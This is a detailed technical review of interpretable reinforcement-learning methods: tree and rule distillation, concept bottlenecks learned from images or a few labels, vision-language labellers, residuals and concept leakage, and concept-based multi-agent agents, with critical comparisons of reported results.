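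INSIGHT, which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024, represents the policy as equations. It extracts objects from images with an adapted image-segmentation model, and a language model explains the equations. Kohler and colleagues reproduce its equations for Pong. Each of four intermediate terms is a weighted sum of up to 24 coordinates, raised to a power, and each action's score is a weighted sum of these terms. Some of the largest weights are on the enemy paddle's horizontal position, which never changes in Pong. Kohler and colleagues suspect that the language model's explanation draws more on prior knowledge of Pong than on the equations.

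SYMPOL (Marton and colleagues, 2024) trains a tree directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. In principle this avoids the problem in the corridor example, where the best simple policy is very different from the teacher. But direct training can be hard. Bastani and colleagues tried an older method that refits a tree throughout training, and it reached a reward of only 104 out of 200 on cart-pole after 200,000 episodes, while VIPER's tree reached 200.

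### How the cost grows with harder control

More recent results come mostly from control tasks, where the simulator supplies quantities such as joint angles and speeds. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled ten trained networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The trees achieved close to the networks' return on most of the simpler tasks, but only about half of it on two simulated walking robots. The table compares some of these results with those of Bastani and colleagues.

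| Study | Task | Tree size | Tree's return | Teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Cart-pole | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Bastani and colleagues | Pong | 769 nodes | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Bastani and colleagues | Half-cheetah (running robot) | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Half-cheetah | up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Walker2d (walking robot) | up to 1,024 leaves | 1,815 | 3,917 |
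| Ringer and Tokic | Lunar lander | up to 1,024 leaves | 233 | 149 |

Robots that need finely graded forces are hard to control with a tree, because a leaf usually holds one fixed action. A tree with 1,024 leaves can then produce at most 1,024 combinations of forces, while a network can vary them smoothly. But on the lunar lander, where the agent picks from a few fixed thrusts, the tree outscored its teacher by 84 points. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the teacher had overfitted and the simpler tree generalised better.

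The half-cheetah results conflict with those of Kohler and colleagues, who report that their much smaller programs matched the teacher on this robot but failed on Walker2d. Ringer and Tokic say they followed the same distillation method, but they describe fitting ordinary trees and mention no tests on differences between concepts, which may explain part of the gap.

Ringer and Tokic then made the trees smaller. Their most successful procedure counts how often the agent reaches each node, removes the least-used nodes in batches and runs the policy again. It undoes a cut if the return falls too far, because a node that the agent rarely reaches may still prevent a crash. On the lunar lander with continuous thrust, the return was 236 with 1,024 leaves, 164 with 126 leaves and 206 with 32. The spread between episodes was 90 or more in each case, so the rise from 126 to 32 leaves could be noise.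 The tree with 32 leaves kept 78% of the teacher's return.

### Can a person still read the result?

How readable a tree is depends on whether the reader wants to check one decision or understand the whole policy. The Pong tree with 769 nodes has 384 tests, but each decision passes through at most 16 of them, so a person could trace any single move in a minute or two. Understanding the whole policy would mean keeping all 384 tests in mind. Kohler and colleagues call VIPER's trees explainable but not interpretable, since nobody could work through a large one unaided. Delfosse and colleagues list shallower trees among their plans for SCoBots.

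A small rule can also be hard to understand. INTERPRETER's printed Seaquest program has only 32 nodes, but one of its tests subtracts a submarine's earlier vertical position from the player's earlier horizontal position. The result means nothing to a person, even though both positions are familiar. Such tests occur because the method allows the difference between any two values. SCoBots avoids them by using a list of relations people chose, such as distance along one axis.

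NUDGE's policies are shorter still, with five rules for GetOut, six for 3Fishes and eight for Loot. But how the agent plays also depends on the rules' weights. When Delfosse and colleagues kept the same rules and set every weight to 1, the Loot score fell from 5.66 to 0.51, about the same as random play (0.57). Reading the rules can also reveal oddities, such as a 3Fishes rule the researchers labelled "right to eat", which sends the agent right when the smaller fish is on its left, away from the fish it should eat.

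Among these studies, only Kohler and colleagues tested policies with human readers, and their test was small. They showed 19 machine learning practitioners four Pong policies, from INTERPRETER, NUDGE, SCoBots and INSIGHT, and asked them to rate each from 0 to 10 on qualities such as interpretability and trust. INTERPRETER came first on each measure and NUDGE second. But the researchers told participants that they didn't have to read the policies carefully, and didn't ask them to predict what an agent would do next. The ratings therefore show which format looked clearest to experts on one of the simplest Atari games. Ringer and Tokic measure readability by the number of leaves and say that user studies are still needed to check this measure.

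Studies also sometimes score a different tree from the one they print. For readability, *ReShap* shows its trees cut to a depth of three, with at most eight leaves, but reports returns for the full trees. Ringer and Tokic avoid this mismatch by measuring each tree's return after every cut.

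## Agents that must learn their concepts from images

Agents that act through trees, rules or programs usually get their concept values from the console's memory or from a simulator. An agent that has only a camera or a screen must work the values out from images, and it will get some of them wrong. Results obtained with correct values therefore understate how much performance the bottleneck would lose in practice. Memory also identifies each object, whereas an agent working from images has to match objects between frames before it can compute a speed.

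Reading objects from the game's memory also saves computing time. Delfosse and colleagues trained their guided SCoBots, for which they had deleted some of the concepts by hand, in an average of 7.5 hours per game, compared with 10.8 for their pixel-based agents, and they attribute the difference to the fast extraction of objects from memory. An agent that had to run an object detector on every frame would save less time.

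### Adding noise to correct concepts

Delfosse and colleagues tested imperfect concepts by adding noise to the true list of objects instead of building a detector. They dropped objects with a probability of 5% and shifted positions at random, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels along each axis. They based these noise levels on an earlier study of learned object detection. Neural SCoBots trained on the noisy concepts did about as well as those trained on noise-free concepts in every game except Kangaroo. Kangaroo scores also vary widely between training runs, so part of that loss may be chance. The test covered only neural action selectors, not decision trees.

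In Pong, the height difference between ball and paddle combines two positions, each with a typical error of 3 pixels, so its own typical error is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 pixels. The paddle is 16 pixels tall, so the agent should usually still return the ball. But a winning shot generally has to come off the outer three pixels at either end of the paddle, a target smaller than the typical error. The agent probably copes with this error because each noisy reading moves the paddle only a little, and errors from successive frames largely cancel.

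A real detector's errors would be harder for agents to handle than the noise in this test. The agents here trained with the noise, so they could learn to allow for it. In a test on correcting concepts, Ye and colleagues added random errors to the concepts of agents that had already trained, and return fell sharply. Random noise also affects all objects alike, while a learned detector tends to fail repeatedly on the same object, such as a ball a few pixels wide.

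### Learning to find the objects without labels

Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, built the first SCoBots that get their objects from images. Their agent works in five stages:

1. A neural network called SPACE learns to rebuild each frame from a background and a set of separate objects. Nobody labels the objects. Two extra training signals help: things that move against a fixed background are probably objects, and the same object should get a similar description in successive frames.
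2. A clustering algorithm sorts the objects into classes by appearance. The researchers set the number of classes in advance and used a small set of named objects to attach labels such as "ball".
3. A tracker matches each object to the nearest one in the previous frame.
4. Fixed formulas compute the relational concepts, as in the original SCoBots.
5. PPO trains a neural action selector on these concepts, and an algorithm called ECLAIRE turns that network into a set of if-then rules.

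The detector was trained first, on 2,048 short clips of a random agent playing, so the game's rewards had no influence on which objects it learned to find. It detected objects best in Boxing. In Pong it often missed the ball, and in Skiing it identified only about four in five objects correctly and labelled many trees as the player. The researchers then trained policies on Pong and Boxing, but left out Skiing because its rewards arrive too late for ordinary training to work.

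The table gives the average scores in the two settings that did best with learned objects and rules. Both used a network with two hidden layers. In Pong, the agent received only the concepts people thought relevant, and in Boxing it received all of them.

| Action selector | Objects | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | true | 19.0 ± 1.9 | 93.0 ± 3.9 |
| Neural network | learned | 16.8 ± 2.3 | 65.0 ± 11.3 |
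| Rules | true | 15.0 ± 3.0 | 91.2 ± 7.7 |
| Rules | learned | 14.4 ± 2.6 | 51.8 ± 8.2 |
| Pixel-based agent | none | 16.4 | 90.3 |

In Pong, switching to learned objects lowers the score by 2.2 points, switching to rules lowers it by 4.0, and doing both lowers it by 4.6. The agent with learned objects and a neural selector scores the same as the pixel-based agent, and the one with rules is 2 points behind.

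In Boxing, by contrast, learned objects alone lower the score by 28.0 points and rules alone by only 1.8, but using both lowers it by 41.2, which is 11.4 more than the sum of the separate losses. Compared with the pixel-based agent, the score is 25.3 points lower with a neural selector and 38.5 points lower with rules, in a game where the maximum is 100.

Grandien and colleagues attribute such losses to errors that accumulate from stage to stage. For example, if the detector misses an object, their formulas set every relational concept that involves the object to zero. In Pong, the vertical distance between ball and paddle is also zero when the paddle is perfectly placed. The action selector can't easily distinguish an undetected ball from a good position, and may keep the paddle still in both cases.

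The tracker also adds errors. It can confuse objects that overlap for several frames, which makes their speeds wrong. This may be why Boxing lost the most even though it had the best detection scores. The boxers spend much of the game close together, and the detection scores left out the tracker. A rule can also switch to a different action when a value moves slightly past a threshold. And a network that has learned to work around a faulty detector may be harder to summarise in rules, which would explain why the loss from using rules was 1.8 points with true objects and 13.2 with learned ones.

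The results depend heavily on the settings. When the Pong agent received all the concepts instead of the selected ones, the network with learned objects still scored 16.8, but its rules scored −7.6. With the selected concepts and one hidden layer instead of two, the network scored −1.0. In Boxing, by contrast, selecting concepts lowered the score with true objects from 93.0 to 78.8. Someone who applied the method to a new game wouldn't know in advance which setting to choose.

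The spreads in the table come from five test episodes of a single trained agent, so they don't show how much the score would vary between training runs. The pixel-based scores come from the SCoBots study, which trained agents three times, for 20 million frames instead of 10 million. A two-point difference in Pong could therefore easily be chance. The gap in Boxing is too large to dismiss as chance, and the shorter training can't explain it either, because agents with true objects reached 93.0 in the same 10 million frames.

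Even the rules are not very readable. Grandien and colleagues say there are many, with long conditions, and that several can apply at once and recommend different actions. The agent then follows the rule with the highest confidence. The detector is also limited because it learns from a random agent's clips, which show only the early part of a game. Its training data will not include any objects that appear only after the player reaches a certain score.

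### Learning concepts from a few hundred labels

Another way to get concepts from images is to have someone label frames with the correct values. This is expensive if every frame needs a label. The concept policy model (CPM), an earlier method that trains the concept predictor and the action selector together, used between 1 and 15 million labels per task in the tests by Ye and colleagues. Their own method, LICORICE, spends a fixed budget of labels over several rounds. Each round works as follows:

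1. **Collect frames.** The current policy plays, and the program keeps each frame with a small probability (2% or 10%, depending on the task). Successive frames are nearly identical, so this thinning gives a more varied set. The program collects four to ten times as many frames as it can afford to label.
2. **Choose frames to label.** Five separate concept predictors train on the labels so far, and each makes predictions for the new frames. The program requests labels for the frames on which the five disagree most. It then retrains them with the new labels and repeats the step until it has used up the round's budget.
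3. **Train the concept predictor** on all the labels collected so far.
4. **Train the action selector** with PPO while the concept predictor stays fixed.

DoorKey, for example, has a budget of 300 labels over two rounds. In each round, the program plays for about 15,000 steps, keeping each frame with a 10% chance, until it has 1,500 frames. It then requests labels for 150 of them. For a concept such as "door is open", the program measures disagreement as the share of the five predictors that differ from the majority, so if four predict that the door is open, the score is 0.2. For continuous quantities such as speed, it uses the variance of the five predictions.

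Repeating the rounds matters because a better policy visits different states. An agent that hasn't yet learned to pick up the key will rarely pass through the door, so few early frames show what lies beyond it. LICORICE can request labels for frames from beyond the door in later rounds, whereas a detector trained only on random play would see few of them.

For Boxing and Pong, the action selector tended to get stuck on what it had learned in early rounds, so the researchers also trained a new selector from scratch at the end. A small penalty for acting differently from the old selector keeps the new agent in states similar to those that already have labels.

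The table compares return on five tasks, as a percentage of the score PPO reaches when given the true concepts. In DynamicObstacles, another small grid task, the agent must reach a goal while avoiding two moving balls. The rivals are three simpler methods that use the same number of labels. One labels the first frames, one labels random frames, and one labels the frames with the most disagreement but does all its labelling at the start of training. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a vision-language model, meaning it takes both images and text.

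| Task | Labels (LICORICE) | Labels (CPM) | LICORICE | Best rival | LICORICE with GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole from images | 500 | 4 million | 100% | 36% | 6% |
| DoorKey | 300 | 4 million | 99% | 89% | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 1 million | 99% | 99% | 88% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | 100% | 96% | 22% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | 100% | 98% | 13% |

CPM scored between 97% and 100% on every task, so LICORICE matched it with at least 2,000 times fewer labels. The comparison with the competing methods slightly favors LICORICE, because Ye and colleagues raised each label budget until LICORICE reached 99% of the ceiling. LICORICE's lead over those methods is large in CartPole, moderate in DoorKey and small in the two Atari games.

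The researchers also removed one part of the method at a time. With only one round, the CartPole score fell to 53%. Without thinning, the DoorKey score fell to 78%, and the labelled frames were much more alike. A frame's concept values lay on average 0.25 from those of its nearest neighbours, compared with 1.12 with thinning. Without choosing by disagreement, the DynamicObstacles score fell to 58%, with a spread of 53 points, so some runs probably failed while others succeeded. No single part mattered much in Boxing.

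In the main experiments, the program simulated a perfect human labeller by reading the correct values from the source code or the console's memory. Each label covers every concept in the frame, so a Pong label consists of seven numbers, and 5,000 labels contain 35,000. A person would have to work these out to the exact pixel by comparing up to four frames, which would be much harder than identifying a bird's wing colour.

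High return also doesn't mean the concept values are right. In Pong, the LICORICE agent with 1,000 labels reached 99% of the ceiling while 65% of its concept values were wrong. With 5,000 labels, 24% were still wrong. The researchers counted a Pong value as wrong unless it was exact, and an error of one or two pixels hardly affects play. The Pong agents in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* needed far higher accuracy, but they used yes-or-no concepts, which an error of a pixel or two rarely changes. A person who reads LICORICE's concept values to see why the agent moved should therefore treat them as approximate.

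### What "no cost to performance" leaves out

Ye and colleagues write in their abstract that LICORICE cuts the number of labels "at no cost to performance". The claim holds relative to the baseline they use as a ceiling, which has the same bottleneck, but neither the main results nor the appendices include an agent trained directly from pixels.

In four of the five tasks, the maximum possible score limits how much a pixel-based agent could gain. PPO with true concepts reached the maximum in CartPole (500) and Pong (21), so a pixel-based agent could at best match it. PPO with true concepts scored 0.97 in DoorKey and 0.91 in DynamicObstacles. Rewards in these MiniGrid tasks can't exceed 1, so a pixel-based agent could beat LICORICE by at most about 0.04 in DoorKey and 0.10 in DynamicObstacles. The true limits are lower because the agent loses some reward for every step.

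Boxing is the exception. PPO with true concepts scored 86.05, while the pixel-based agent of Delfosse and colleagues scored 90.3 on v5 and 99.5 on v4. The performance cost could therefore be about 4 to 13 points, though the scores come from studies with different training set-ups. The 86.05 may also be low for a concept agent, since unguided SCoBots, which get more concepts than the eight boxer coordinates that LICORICE uses, scored 97.1.

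The missing experiment would take little compute. The researchers could train the same network without concept labels and let the action selector use all of its image features. Their runs took under 20 hours each for Boxing and Pong, under 9 each for CartPole and DoorKey, and under 2 for DynamicObstacles. If the pixel-based agents trained at the same speed, five runs on each task would take at most 300 hours on one graphics card.

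Grandien and colleagues compare a pixel-based agent with one that uses learned concepts, but they learn the concepts without labels. Their Boxing agent scored 65.0, about 21 points below LICORICE. This suggests that a few thousand labels can recover most of the score lost to a poor detector, although the two agents also used different concepts and trained for different lengths of time.

### Vision-language models as labellers

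Ye and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could replace the human labeller. They gave it the frames with written instructions and asked for the concept values. The resulting agents reached 83% of the ceiling in DoorKey and 88% in DynamicObstacles, but less than 25% in the other three tasks. In Pong they reached 13%, which means losing by about 15 points.

GPT-4o was worst at exact coordinates and at anything that required comparing frames. In Pong, it got the ball's position wrong 98% to 99% of the time. In Boxing, between 67% and 93% of its coordinates were wrong, even with a tolerance of five pixels. It also made mistakes on simple questions, such as whether the door was open in DoorKey, which it got wrong 38% of the time. Random guessing would be wrong half the time.

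In CartPole, GPT-4o's average squared error on the pole's angle was 0.01, which the researchers count among its better results. That is a typical error of about 0.1 radians, and the angle ranges only from −0.21 to 0.21. If angles were spread evenly over that range, always answering "upright" would give an average squared error of about 0.015. GPT-4o's angle labels were therefore nearly useless for balancing the pole, and its errors on the two velocities were much larger.

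Extra labels helped only sometimes. In DoorKey, return rose from 71% to 83% when the label budget increased from 100 to 300, but in Boxing it fell from 34% to 22% when the budget increased from 1,000 to 3,000. More labels average out random errors, but they can't correct a mistake that the labeller makes every time.

The DoorKey agent did fairly well although about 31% of its concept values were wrong. One reason may be that the action selector trains on the predictor's outputs rather than the true values, so it can learn to use consistent mistakes. If the predictor always puts the key one cell too far left, the selector can still learn to go to the correct cell. However, the wrong value would mislead a person who read it, and correcting it would send the agent to the wrong cell.

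GPT-4o is an old model by now, and current models would probably label these frames better. Researchers have since also found other ways to use such models. iTRACE, the system introduced in *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), has the model write a program for extracting concepts instead of labelling frames one by one:

1. The researchers give the model a short description of the game and some sample images, and it lists the concepts an agent would need. For Skiing, it chose the position of the next gate and the nearest tree, and the skier's horizontal position and speed.
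2. A separate program, Segment Anything, outlines the objects in each image. The vision-language model names the outlines in a few examples and writes code that computes the concepts from them.
3. The code runs on frames recorded during play, and a small image network learns to reproduce its results, which is much faster than outlining objects at every step.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a decision tree on the network's outputs. Each test in the tree uses one concept, and each leaf holds a short weighted sum of concepts instead of a fixed action.

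Positions come from the outlines, so the system avoids GPT-4o's main weakness, reading coordinates off an image. A person can also check the code once instead of checking 5,000 labels one by one. The code for concepts that span several frames, such as speed, still had to be adapted by hand.

iTRACE reports that its agents match pixel-based ones, the comparison missing from LICORICE. It also reports that its tree outperforms a neural network that receives the same concepts, which is a reason for caution about the first result. A reasonably sized network can closely imitate a small tree, so if it scores lower, it probably trained badly. If the pixel-based agents also trained badly, matching them would be less impressive.

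*CDE* (2025) criticises SCoBots and LICORICE for requiring people to define concepts in advance, since the right concepts may change from one environment to the next. It uses outlines of objects from a vision-language model instead. Because these may be inaccurate, the agent learns from them as an additional training signal rather than acting on them directly. This protects the agent from bad outlines but gives up the bottleneck, so a person can't trace an action back to a concept.

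Agents that combine logical rules with a neural policy need functions that decide when a concept such as "left" applies. Someone has to write these functions, and a concept's meaning can differ between games. In *GRAIL* (2026), a language model writes a first version of each function, which then guides the agent as it learns what the concept means in that game.

### Robots and continuous control

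A robot can read its joint angles from sensors, so only concepts about its surroundings have to come from images. A bottleneck should therefore reduce performance less than in Atari, where everything comes from the screen. But recent robot studies that use concepts generally don't restrict the policy to them, so they don't measure how much a bottleneck reduces performance.

*ECoMEM* (2026) gives a real robot arm a memory of concepts that updates five or ten times a second. Its two tasks, ScoopPour and CupSwitch, each have a target count, so the robot has to keep track of what it has already done. With the memory, the robot succeeded in 68 of 79 attempts (86%). The same pretrained control model, π0.5, trained on identical data but without the memory, succeeded in 5 of 58 (9%). This gap mainly shows the value of remembering, because the weaker system had no memory. The robot with the memory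 also receives camera images directly, so its actions can depend on information that no concept describes.

*HiMaCon* (2025) discovers its concepts from unlabelled recordings of robots handling objects, and the concepts don't have human names. The policy learns to predict them while it learns to choose actions. Predicting concepts shapes what the network learns, but the network doesn't use the predictions to choose actions. A person can't read the concepts or use them to correct the robot.

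The closest tests of a real bottleneck are small simulated tasks. LICORICE's CartPole agent learned four continuous quantities from images and reached the maximum score, but it chose between only two actions. The insulin-dosing simulator in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* is nearer to a real use, but the concept predictors there made no errors, so it doesn't test how an agent performs with imperfectly learned concepts. When Ringer and Tokic distilled the networks of walking robots into trees, the robots lost about half their return. The robots had exact joint angles and speeds from the simulator, so the loss came from the trees, and errors in reading concepts from a camera would add to it.

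## Policies that let some non-concept information through

A concept list can also leave something out, and better labels or longer training won't recover the return that this costs. A soft bottleneck makes up for the gap with a second, unnamed input to the action selector:

action = f(g(state), r(state))

where g(state) is the list of named concept values and r(state), the residual, is a list of k numbers that training can use for anything. With k = 0 the residual disappears and the bottleneck is hard. A larger k leaves more room for what the concepts miss, but the agent may then base its actions on numbers nobody can read.

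### The concept policy model

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built both versions for teams of robots. Their method is the concept policy model that Ye and colleagues later used as a baseline for LICORICE. People name the concepts, and a program supplies the correct values during training. The whole network trains at once to maximise

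L_RL − c × (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lⱼ)

L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning objective. Each of the other terms is the prediction error on one concept, measured with squared error for continuous concepts and a classification loss suited to rare cases for categorical ones. The weight c was 10.

A step called whitening removes correlations among all the numbers in the bottleneck layer, to keep the residual from duplicating the concepts. The researchers ran only two iterations of it because more tended to destabilise training, so some correlation remains. Even complete whitening wouldn't ensure that the residual is independent of the concepts. For example, if a concept x is distributed symmetrically around zero, x² is uncorrelated with x although x determines it completely.

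The test was a game of tag between teams of two, three or five robots. One team tried to reach a goal, and the other defended it by tagging attackers, which required being close to one and facing it. Only the defenders learned, using a multi-agent version of PPO. The attackers followed one of three scripts, moving randomly or approaching along the left or right side. The five concepts were whether an opponent is in tagging range, which script the attackers are following, which opponent to pursue, and the relative orientation and position of each opponent.

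All the agents received positions, velocities and orientations instead of images, so the baseline is an unrestricted network on the same inputs. The hard agents had all five concepts, while the soft agents had only the first three plus a residual of 23, 52 or 78 units, depending on team size. The table shows the defenders' win rates. In the "corrected" columns, a program replaced every wrong concept value with the right one at each step.

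| Game | Hard | Hard, corrected | Soft | Soft, corrected | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2, simulated | 83% | 84% | 51% | 55% | 19% |
| 3 against 3, simulated | 74% | 80% | 55% | 57% | 16% |
| 5 against 5, simulated | 78% | 86% | 32% | 40% | 31% |
| 2 against 2, real robots | 25% | 95% | 10% | 0% | 35% |

The hard and soft agents in the table also had different concepts, so comparing them can't show whether a residual helps. Zabounidis and colleagues tested this separately by training hard agents on only the three concepts that the soft agents had. These agents won 23% of the two-player games and 27% of the three-player games. Adding a residual raised the win rates to 51% and 55%, while adding the two missing concepts by name raised them to 83% and 74%. Naming the concepts probably helped more because labels teach the network orientation and position directly, whereas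 a residual has to learn them from rewards.

Training with a residual was also less stable. Each simulated score comes from two training runs. The soft agents' win rates had a spread of 35 points in the two-player game and 31 in the three-player game, because some runs did about as well as the hard agents and others did much worse. The hard agents' spread was never above 4 points. With five players a side, no soft run did well.

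The hard bottleneck outperformed the unrestricted network by 47 to 64 points in simulation. A gap this large means that the unrestricted network trained badly, even though the researchers tuned the settings extensively. On the real robots, the unrestricted network drove in circles and tagged constantly, whatever its opponents did. The result is good evidence that concept labels help agents learn a difficult game, but weak evidence about how the bottleneck would compare with a baseline that has learned to play.

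### Correcting concepts with and without a residual

In simulation, correcting the concepts raised win rates by 1 to 8 points, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The benefit was clearer on real robots. The agents had trained only in simulation, and real robots move and turn differently, so the concept predictor made many more errors. The hard agent misidentified the opponent to pursue 92% of the time, compared with 20% in simulation. Correcting all its concepts raised its wins from 5 games in 20 to 19, so the action selector had transferred well to the real robots.

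The soft agent won 2 of 20 games without corrections and none when its three concepts were corrected. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that the move to real robots also distorted the residual, which can't be corrected. But the hard agent, which has no residual, won only 20% of its games when they corrected the same three concepts, so these corrections were of little use even without a residual. Correcting only orientation and position raised the hard agent's win rate to 80%. The soft agent had no concepts for these, so any information it had about them was in the residual. A soft agent with all five concepts might have responded to correction, but the researchers didn't train one.

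More corrections didn't always produce more wins. The hard agent won 80% of its games when the program corrected only orientation and position, but 60% when it corrected everything except the attackers' script. Each condition had 20 games, so the gap of four wins could easily be chance.

### Leakage through a named concept

A residual is visible in the network's design, but unnamed information can also be hidden in a concept's own value. Researchers call this leakage, and it can happen whenever a concept is a continuous number and the reward influences how the network computes it.

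Suppose an agent stands in front of a door, and its only concept is "door is open", a number from 0 to 1. If the door is closed, the agent earns a point by waiting. If the door is open, the agent must go through and turn left or right, and it earns a point only if it turns towards the goal. No concept describes which side the goal is on. The four situations below are equally likely.

| Door | Goal | True value | Leaky value | Average points, true value | Points, leaky value |
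|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Closed | right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Open | left | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Open | right | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

With the true value, the agent must guess which way to turn, so it averages 0.75 points. With the leaky value, the action selector can learn to wait below 0.5, turn left between 0.5 and 0.95, and turn right above 0.95, which earns a point every time. The leak barely affects concept accuracy. Every value is correct when rounded to yes or no, and the average squared error is 0.01/4 = 0.0025. Even with a weight of 10, the penalty is 0.025, a tenth of the 0.25 points gained. A stronger penalty would favour a smaller gap, such as 0.99 instead of 0.9, but the agent could still use the gap.

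The bottleneck then seems not to reduce performance, but its explanations are incomplete. Someone who reads "door is open: 0.9" would not learn why the agent turned left. Correcting the value can also lower performance. If a person changes 0.9 to the true value of 1, the agent turns right, away from the goal, and its average falls back to 0.75.

Rounding the value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the action selector stops this leakage and lowers the return to 0.75. Rounding is harder for positions and speeds, because small differences in them matter for play. Another safeguard is to keep the reward from influencing the concept predictor, as LICORICE does. Joint training, as in the concept policy model, favors predictors that encode extra information. Such leakage may explain part of the improvement Koh and colleagues got from joint training on bird photographs.

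### Hard bottlenecks in teams of agents

Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained teams of agents that act only on their own estimates of human-named concepts, such as each player's position and orientation, with no residual. The agents played three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments: Collaborative Cooking, where they make and deliver tomato soup; Clean Up, where they harvest fruit that grows only if someone cleans a river; and Capture the Flag.

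The training loss is PPO's usual loss plus λ times the concept error. Grupen trained ten policies at each of nine values of λ, from 0.01 to 10. With λ at 0.5 or below, the bottleneck agents matched PPO agents trained without the concept loss. Above 0.75 their reward fell, and at 5 or more it dropped to zero in all but the easiest setting, because the concept error overwhelmed the reward signal. The chart comparing the agents doesn't give exact scores, so the bottleneck agents could have done slightly worse even at low λ. The PPO agents had the same architecture, so the test mainly measures how much reward is lost by making the bottleneck's values match named concepts. A larger unrestricted network might have scored higher.

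The performance loss disappears at small values of λ, where leakage is also penalized least. Grupen checked for leakage in Clean Up by replacing every concept estimate with the true value during play. Reward fell slightly, which Grupen takes as a sign of a little leakage. But the replacement removes any hidden information, which lowers reward, and also corrects mistakes, which should raise it, so a small net drop could result from a larger leak. More reassuringly, when Grupen blocked the reward signal from reaching the concept predictor in one kitchen, so that training for reward could not push hidden information into the concepts, the agents' final reward was about the same.

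### What the concept estimates showed about coordination

Because these agents act only on their concept estimates, blanking an estimate should remove that information from their decisions. With a residual, the same test would prove little, since the information could still get through. Grupen used it to ask whether agents were working together:

1. Choose an agent and replace its estimates about its teammate with a fixed value, such as zero.
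2. Let the team play, and measure how far its reward falls.
3. If reward falls sharply, the agent was relying on its teammate. If it stays the same, the agent was working alone.

In a kitchen with a full set of ingredients and tools on each side, some teams split the work, with one agent carrying tomatoes to the pot and the other delivering the soup. When the teammate concepts were blanked, these teams' reward collapsed. Other teams cooked separately on opposite sides, and blanking the concepts did not reduce their reward. In a kitchen with a barrier that forces agents to pass items across, blanking reduced every policy's reward to nearly zero.

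Blanking an agent's estimates about itself revealed agents that contributed nothing. One team had an agent that never moved, and blanking its estimates did not change the reward. In Capture the Flag, the pattern of losses suggested that one red agent was attacking and the other defending, and a recording of the game confirmed it.

Grupen also blanked the teammate concepts one at a time. Only blanking the teammate's orientation lowered reward, which was surprising, since a cook would seem to need to know where the other cook is. The blank value itself might have confused the network, so Grupen repeated the test with the orientation estimate that each agent encountered most often, and reward still fell. When Grupen retrained the agents without an orientation concept, they came to rely on whether the teammate was holding soup.

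Grupen concludes that the agents had learned a brittle convention that depends on a single signal, but leakage could also explain the result. The action selector receives orientation as continuous scores for the four directions, which could also carry information about the teammate's position. Replacing the scores with any fixed value would remove that information along with the orientation. The check on true concept values doesn't settle the question because it used Clean Up, not the kitchens.

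### Concepts that only guide learning

*CDE*, which learns from object outlines without acting on them directly, goes further than a soft bottleneck. The method trains robot arms from a wrist-mounted camera and works as follows:

1. A language model reads the task description and names the objects involved, such as "microwave door handle".
2. A vision model outlines these objects in the camera images.
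3. The agent's network turns each image into two lists of unnamed numbers, one for when the object is in view and one for when it isn't. The outline determines which list the action selector receives.
4. The network must be able to redraw the outline from the first list. The agent gets extra reward where the redrawing is poor, which encourages it to explore views of the object that it has not yet learned.

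The concepts have readable names, though a language model chooses them. The only part of the policy's input with a plain meaning is the switch that indicates whether the object is visible.

In simulation, with outlines from the vision model, *CDE* outperformed agents that learned from images alone, and its other baselines, on four of five tasks, the exception being opening a cabinet. One of those four tasks was turning a knob, although in a separate check the vision model's outlines of the knob were almost entirely wrong. Their intersection over union with the true outlines was only 0.7%. The agent can't have been relying on a correct outline, so the outline doesn't explain its behaviour.

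Much of the benefit seems to come from exploration. Without the extra reward, average success over the five tasks fell from 88% to 44%. Agents that received the outlines directly as an additional image channel were much more sensitive than *CDE* to errors in them. With heavy artificial noise in the outlines, these agents' success fell as low as 30% on one task, while *CDE* stayed at 70% or above on all five.

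### Bottlenecks without human names

Other researchers keep the bottleneck but have the agent learn its own concepts. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of agents that each observe only part of a game. Each agent turns its history of observations and actions into 8 to 24 concepts, then estimates how good each action is from those concepts alone. Each concept is a list of numbers, so it can carry much more information than a yes-or-no answer. An extra loss trains the agent to reconstruct its observation from the concepts.

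On a hard battle in the strategy game StarCraft II, with 8 units against 9, the concept agents won more than 90% of the time and did better than QMIX, a standard method that uses an ordinary network in place of the concepts. The comparison may favour the concept agents, because each one also uses its teammates' concepts when it chooses an action, whereas a QMIX agent uses only its own history. Performance on this battle dropped sharply when the bottleneck had 8 concepts instead of 24.

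People are involved only at the end, when they try to work out what the concepts mean. Sun and colleagues measured how strongly each concept affects the reconstruction of each part of the observation, then matched every part to one concept. In one run, concept 9 corresponded to a particular enemy and became more active just as the team began a counter-attack. The label describes what the concept is most closely linked to, but the concept may also encode other things.

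*Prism* uses the narrowest bottleneck. It groups the internal features of a trained Go-playing network into 64 clusters, and a new policy receives only the number of the current cluster, with no continuous values that could carry extra information. Overriding the cluster changed the agent's move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials, so the clusters influence play. Replacing the agent's moves with random ones whenever cluster 16 was active lowered its win rate from 100% to 51.8%, although this happened in only 15.4% of positions. This shows that cluster 16 is important, but not what it represents.

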